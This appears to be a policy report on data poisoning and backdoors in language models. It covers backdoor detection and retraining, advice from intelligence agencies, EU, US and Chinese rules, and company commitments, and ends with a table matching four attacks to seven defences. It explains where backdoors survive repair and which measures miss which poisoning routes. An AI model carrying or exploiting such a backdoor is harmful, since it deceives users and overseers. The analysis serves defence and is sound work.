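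Reese and colleagues say that no current repair can guarantee that a backdoor is completely gone. A test can show that the known trigger has stopped working, but the model may have a second trigger or still respond to a variation of the first.

If the trigger is known, detecting when a backdoor is active may be more reliable than trying to remove it. The TrojAI test team trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of 40 language models, using inputs with and without the trigger. The classifiers could usually tell when a backdoor was active, with a median AUC of 0.993. They did less well, with an average AUC of 0.865, when the model had learned to give the attacker's response some time after the trigger rather than immediately. An operator could use such a classifier to block the model's answer, but would need to know the trigger to train it.

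### Starting again

Retraining on clean data is the most reliable remedy. The best evidence is that in poisoning experiments such as Hu's, the comparison models trained on clean data never showed the planted behaviour.

It is also by far the most expensive remedy. Training Tilde's model took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or roughly 80 days on the project's 768 chips, and used about a third as much text as Olmo 3. In the meantime, users of a compromised model would have to rely on an older one or accept the risk.

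Retraining helps only if the developer has found the poison in its data, because otherwise the new model will learn the same backdoor. A known trigger or a repeated web address makes the search easy. If the poison doesn't contain the trigger, as in *Winter Soldier*, the developer may have to drop everything from the suspect source, which it can do only if it recorded where each document came from.

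## What have governments and firms proposed, and what would it stop?

Governments have mostly offered advice, and the few binding rules protect data better against theft than against poisoning. The advice would help a developer whose labelling vendor gets hacked or whose software supplier sends a tampered update. It would do little about text that a government publishes openly on the web. AI companies have made fairly specific promises about guarding their models' weights, but fewer about protecting training data.

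### Advice from intelligence agencies

The most detailed official advice on training data came out in May 2025. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, wrote it with the FBI, the US cyber agency CISA, and cyber agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, rather than companies that build large models. Its ten recommendations fall into four groups.

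| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Know where data came from and whether it has changed | Use reliable sources and record provenance; check hashes; sign each revision |
| Keep outsiders away from it | Use trusted computing systems; classify data and limit access; encrypt it; store it on certified devices |
| Leave less to steal | Mask private details; erase old drives |
| Keep the defences current | Repeat risk assessments |

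The six recommendations in the middle two rows mostly guard against theft, although access limits also reduce the number of people who can alter a file. The top row matters most against poisoning. The agencies want developers to record every change to a dataset in a log that nobody can edit afterwards, with the signature of the person who made the change. Before each training run, software would check the database's certificate. If the check failed, the developer would stop the run and audit the whole database.

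Digital signatures would help in a busy data lake, where engineers alter files so often that a changed checksum rarely looks suspicious. A change without an engineer's signature would stand out, so an intruder would have to steal a signing key or tamper with a filtering program whose output the developer signs automatically.

The agencies offer much less guidance on text from the open web. They call filtering it "a best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical to prescribe exact methods. They advise any organisation that lacks the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. A company building a general chatbot is unlikely to follow that advice.

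Some of their other suggestions look weak against a state. For example, a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. This could backfire with news. The Pravda network republishes the same stories on at least 150 domains, so a simple count of websites would make its claims look well supported. The developer would have to count sites under common control as one, but the owners can hide the connection.

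If the poisoned examples are few, the agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber them, so that the model "forgets" them. Extra clean data might weaken a planted opinion, but it made little difference to the backdoors in Souly's fine-tuning experiments.

The agencies' rule of thumb for telling sabotage from ordinary decline has a similar weakness. A model gradually gets worse as its training data goes out of date, so the agencies treat slow decline as probably innocent and abrupt change as a sign of attack. This could catch a clumsy attacker, but a dormant backdoor causes no change until somebody triggers it, and a patient saboteur could make a logistics model's forecasts slightly less accurate each month.

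### Advice on suppliers

In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners published guidance on AI supply chains that concentrates on what a buyer should ask of other companies. The NSA issued the same guidance in March 2026, and Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* summarises that release.

The agencies tell organisations to keep outside data on isolated machines until automated tests have scanned it, and to keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved. They also recommend asking for an AI bill of materials, essentially a list of the datasets, models and software in a product. Contracts could give the buyer audit rights and bar the supplier from training on the buyer's data. Suppliers should report incidents as soon as they discover them.

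Prompt reporting could have helped Notion, which learned of the second Fireworks breach nine days after it began. Mercor's customers could have checked a bill of materials to see whether the company used LiteLLM. The list wouldn't have prevented the break-in, but it would have shortened the search for affected suppliers.

Another suggestion is the reproducible build, in which the developer publishes a model's components with instructions, and the user builds the model and checks that it matches the developer's. This works well for ordinary software, but repeating the training of Tilde's 30-billion-parameter model would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours, and small differences in how chips do arithmetic could still produce slightly different weights. Users of a large language model would therefore normally have to trust somebody else's check.

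The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is meant to become the basis of a global standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. According to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the code asks developers and operators to keep a full inventory of their assets and the connections between them. It also asks operators to include attacks specific to AI in their disaster recovery plans. This is sensible because a normal recovery plan restores the latest backup, which is probably poisoned too if the dataset was poisoned.

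None of this advice is law. A company can ignore it unless a contract or a regulator makes it a condition.

### How far ordinary security goes

Sherman argues that organisations should start with the security standards they already have. For each kind of data, they would work out which existing controls apply and look for gaps. His shorter brief suggests choosing controls by whether the data is stored, moving or in use, by who is likely to attack it, or by who supplies it. A hospital with labelled scans, for example, could encrypt the stored files, find out which hacking groups target hospitals, and investigate the firm that labelled the scans.

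He calls the last approach "Know Your Supplier", after the checks that banks and exporters run on their customers. A buyer would find out who owns a supplier, whether a hostile government could influence it, and how carefully it vets the data it passes on.

The known incidents support much of his argument. Stolen logins, a storage link that granted too much access, and tampered packages explain most of what went wrong at Mercor, Fireworks and Microsoft, and companies have dealt with such problems for decades. But the public record probably understates poisoning's share of the risk, because a few altered documents are much harder to notice than stolen data put up for auction.

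Supplier checks are also impractical for web crawls, which have no single supplier to investigate. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive came from 33.1 million domains, and investigating 10,000 of them at an hour each would take one person about five years. Screening suppliers by nationality is quicker but crude. Olmo 3's developers used reasoning traces from Alibaba's QwQ model, and a rule against any supplier that a rival government might influence would have excluded those traces without any evidence of tampering.

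Sherman makes two exceptions to his argument, poisoning and backdoors. He refers organisations facing these to emerging research on filtering data and testing models, but those methods have worked mainly against crude poison and simple backdoors. He also leaves AI agents out of his framework to keep it simple, although a backdoor can do the most direct damage in an agent.

Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will succeed. He wants them to demand provenance records when a dataset is created, rather than when a system is ready for use. He also recommends war games in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable answers from their software. This is probably the best advice for a defence ministry, since it doesn't depend on detecting the poisoning. An analyst who has practised checking a model's output against a second source would catch some errors whatever their cause.

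### The EU's rules and their new dates

The EU's AI Act is binding and explicitly names data poisoning. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on pretrained components, such as a downloaded base model. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants or assessing credit.

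These duties don't apply yet. Standalone high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. CMS, a law firm, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

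Even once it takes effect, Article 15 won't cover many of the systems that a state might want to poison. It applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot isn't normally one, even if poisoned data changes how it describes a disputed island. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover an army's target-recognition model.

The largest general-purpose models come under another provision, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Their developers must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The provision doesn't mention poisoning. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 115* includes datasets among the things a developer might secure, but the dangers it lists are mostly leaks, theft, unauthorised access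 and cyberattacks. That list clearly covers an intruder in a data lake, but probably not a propagandist who posts comments on public websites, since he hasn't broken into anything.

Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared both provisions with machine-learning research and found shortcomings. They read the law as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. That reading fits sabotage that makes a model perform worse, but it fits poorly with a backdoor, which leaves ordinary performance intact.

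The Act also makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template asks larger companies to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of text. This could expose heavy use of a big state broadcaster's site, but a network of small propaganda sites might not appear on the list.

Developers of the largest AI models can show that they comply with EU rules by following a voluntary code, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The glossary of that code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), defines a serious outside attacker as a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. An intelligence service could easily exceed that. The glossary also defines insider threats, including industrial spies who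 have infiltrated a company, but it doesn't define state attackers. Developers can still plan for state attackers, but the code sets no minimum standard for doing so.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. If a company's model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines would help investigators after a model's weights are stolen. A developer that found altered files before training on them might not have to report anything, because no model would have been involved.

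### American rules on vendors and defence contracts

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, restricts deals that would give "countries of concern" access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. As issued, it listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies at least half owned by those countries or by companies based there, and people who live mainly in those countries. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and its due-diligence and audit duties followed on 6 October 2025.

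A labelling contract counts as a vendor agreement under the rule. Suppose an American developer wants a firm in Shanghai to label medical scans from 20,000 American patients. The threshold for health data is 10,000 people, so the developer could go ahead only if it met security requirements set by CISA, which are meant to keep the vendor from seeing the data in identifiable form. The rule would still apply if the developer removed the patients' names first. For biometric data, such as facial images used to identify people, the threshold is 1,000 people.

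The rule protects Americans' data from foreign governments, so it does little to stop poisoned data from coming in. A developer can still buy ordinary text from a Chinese supplier. The rule doesn't cover a pharmacist's answer about combining two medicines, because the answer contains no patient's details. It also doesn't cover a rater in Kenya who takes a foreign government's bribe, unless the Justice Department has already put him on its list. Because the rule regulates business deals, it does nothing to stop hackers.

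The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deals with poisoning more directly. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. Section 1513 requires a security framework for contractors who supply or host AI, covering supply-chain risks such as data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. The framework does not bind contractors until the Pentagon puts it into its purchasing rules.

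The act also directs the Pentagon to keep AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company off Pentagon systems. That removes an obvious route for Chinese influence, but it doesn't address American models trained on poisoned web pages or on text from a Chinese model.

Defence contract terms affect only companies that want the Pentagon's business, but many leading developers do. If the Pentagon required a provenance record for every dataset, a developer would probably find it simpler to keep such records for all its models than for the military version alone. The protection this provides depends largely on how strict the final terms are. A developer that had never looked for poison could honestly promise that its data contains no *known* poison, and the NSA and its partners recommend asking suppliers for a certificate of roughly that kind.

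### China's rules for training data

China regulates training data more closely than the United States or the EU does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to use lawful sources and to improve the accuracy and objectivity of their training data. Developers must also write clear labelling instructions, train their labellers and check samples of the work. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, not to a company's internal research.

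A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers should assess each source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The document also tells developers to mix foreign sources with domestic ones, and says nobody should both label and review data in the same task.

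National standards on the same subjects, including one for pretraining and fine-tuning data and another for labelling, took effect on 1 November 2025. They are formally voluntary, but a company needs to file with the authorities before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, and officials expect the company to meet the security standard, so a large developer can't easily ignore that standard.

Separating labelling from review would make bribery harder, for the same reason that a second rater does. The sampling rule is much less useful against deliberate poisoning. If one document in a thousand were poisoned, a sample of 4,000 would contain about four. Even if the reviewers recognised all four, the dataset would pass with a score of 99.9%, because the rule allows up to 160 bad items in the sample.

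The rule makes more sense as a way to keep out content that officials dislike. The standard's list of harmful content includes subversion and damage to the country's image, so the rule could exclude a source full of accurate foreign reporting and accept one full of domestic propaganda. These rules probably make it harder for a foreign government to slant a Chinese model, partly because they ensure that the model is already slanted toward the Chinese government's views.

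### What AI companies have promised

AI companies acknowledge that outsiders could poison their data. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes attackers placing malicious content on web pages that crawlers will later visit, and says this content doesn't have to be sophisticated.

Companies' most specific commitments concern model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened security for its most capable model at the time and said it had more than 100 security controls. These included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic said the controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

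Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have made promises that a regulator can examine. Meta refused to sign. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the chapter includes requirements on cyber security, physical security and insider risk. The chapter's security annex calls for background checks on staff and contractors who could reach unreleased weights. It also asks companies to check training data for signs of tampering, but lets them choose the method.

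| Measure | A commitment or requirement | Still only a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier audits | Microsoft makes suppliers that handle its personal or confidential data confirm every year that they meet its rules, and some need an outside assessment | Audit rights over every AI supplier |
| Split access | Anthropic's two-person rule for weights | Two people to approve each change to training data |
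| Background checks | EU code signatories' checks on people who could reach unreleased weights | Checks on a labelling vendor's raters |
| Insider controls | Anthropic's limits on data leaving the systems that hold weights | A signed record of who changed which training file |
| Data inventories | The EU's public summary of training content | A full internal inventory, as in Britain's code and Google's Secure AI Framework |

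The middle column covers only public commitments and legal requirements, so it may leave out controls that developers already use. For example, a company could require two approvals for changes to its training data and have good reasons not to publicise this, but customers can't rely on a control that the company has never promised.

The emphasis on weights can leave gaps in protection against sabotage. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example policy for a hypothetical developer on the website of the evaluation group METR, requires strong protection for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market. That threshold is reasonable for theft, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when he can download a better one. It makes no sense for sabotage, because a bank or a hospital may rely on a model well behind the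 best open one, and a backdoor in it would still be dangerous.

Developers have less control over labelling vendors' workers. Extending background checks to Mercor's nearly five million registered experts would be expensive and wouldn't identify a real doctor under pressure from her home government. Having a second expert review the most sensitive answers would probably achieve more for the money.

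### Four attacks against seven measures

The table applies the main proposals to four cases. In the first, a state posts thousands of comments supporting its claim to an island. In the second, its newspapers print the same claim for years. In the third, an intruder with one stolen login changes the grading rules at a labelling vendor. In the last, an attacker publishes a malicious version of a software package that developers use in training.

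| Measure | Web comments | State media | Breached vendor | Tampered update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for web text | Prevent some, if they score comments separately | Miss most, since ordinary sites also carry the text | Miss it, since vendor data arrives another way | Miss it |
| Hashes and signatures | Miss them, since the page is authentic | Miss it, for the same reason | Reveal changes made after the vendor signed the file | Reveal a swapped file, but miss one from a hijacked release system |
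| Supplier checks and audits | Miss them, since there is no supplier | Miss it, unless the developer licenses the articles | Prevent some break-ins by exposing weak security | Prevent few, since much of the software is free and has no contract |
| Two people approve each change | Misses them | Misses it | Prevents it, since the intruder has one login | Prevents it if the attacker has one account |
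| Quarantine and delayed updates | Miss them, since the text looks normal | Miss it | Reveal it, if an expert rereads the rules | Prevent it, if someone finds the attack quickly |
| Tests of the finished model | Reveal a large shift | Reveal a gap between languages | Reveal broad damage, but miss a backdoor | Miss it, unless it altered the model |
| US rule on bulk data | Misses them | Misses it | Misses it, since a break-in isn't a deal | Misses it |

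Delaying updates takes little effort, and a developer that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, because the malicious versions were on PyPI for less than two hours each time. The same delay would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because about nine months passed before anyone discovered the tampering. Delaying also leaves a company exposed for longer when an update fixes a flaw that hackers are already using. An exception for urgent security fixes would reduce this exposure, though an attacker could label a malicious release as urgent.

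Two-person approval fails if an intruder has both people's logins, as in LiteLLM's early account of the October attack. A vendor could make this harder by having the second person approve from a separate system that the first person can't reach.

State media is the hardest of the four to stop because the publisher is real, the page is authentic and the developer's crawler has copied it correctly. Blocking official outlets would leave in place most of the state-coordinated text that Waight's team found in Chinese web data. Comparing a model's answers across languages can reveal the slant, but the developer then has to decide what a fair answer would be and give some sources less weight.

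The vendor column would change if the intruder only copied files, as the thieves at Mercor are known to have done. Signatures and approval of changes would not stop the copying, and encryption would help little if the intruder had a login that could open the files. The developer would lose less if the work stayed on the developer's platform and each expert saw only the current task. A break-in at the vendor would then expose a list of workers instead of the developer's plans.
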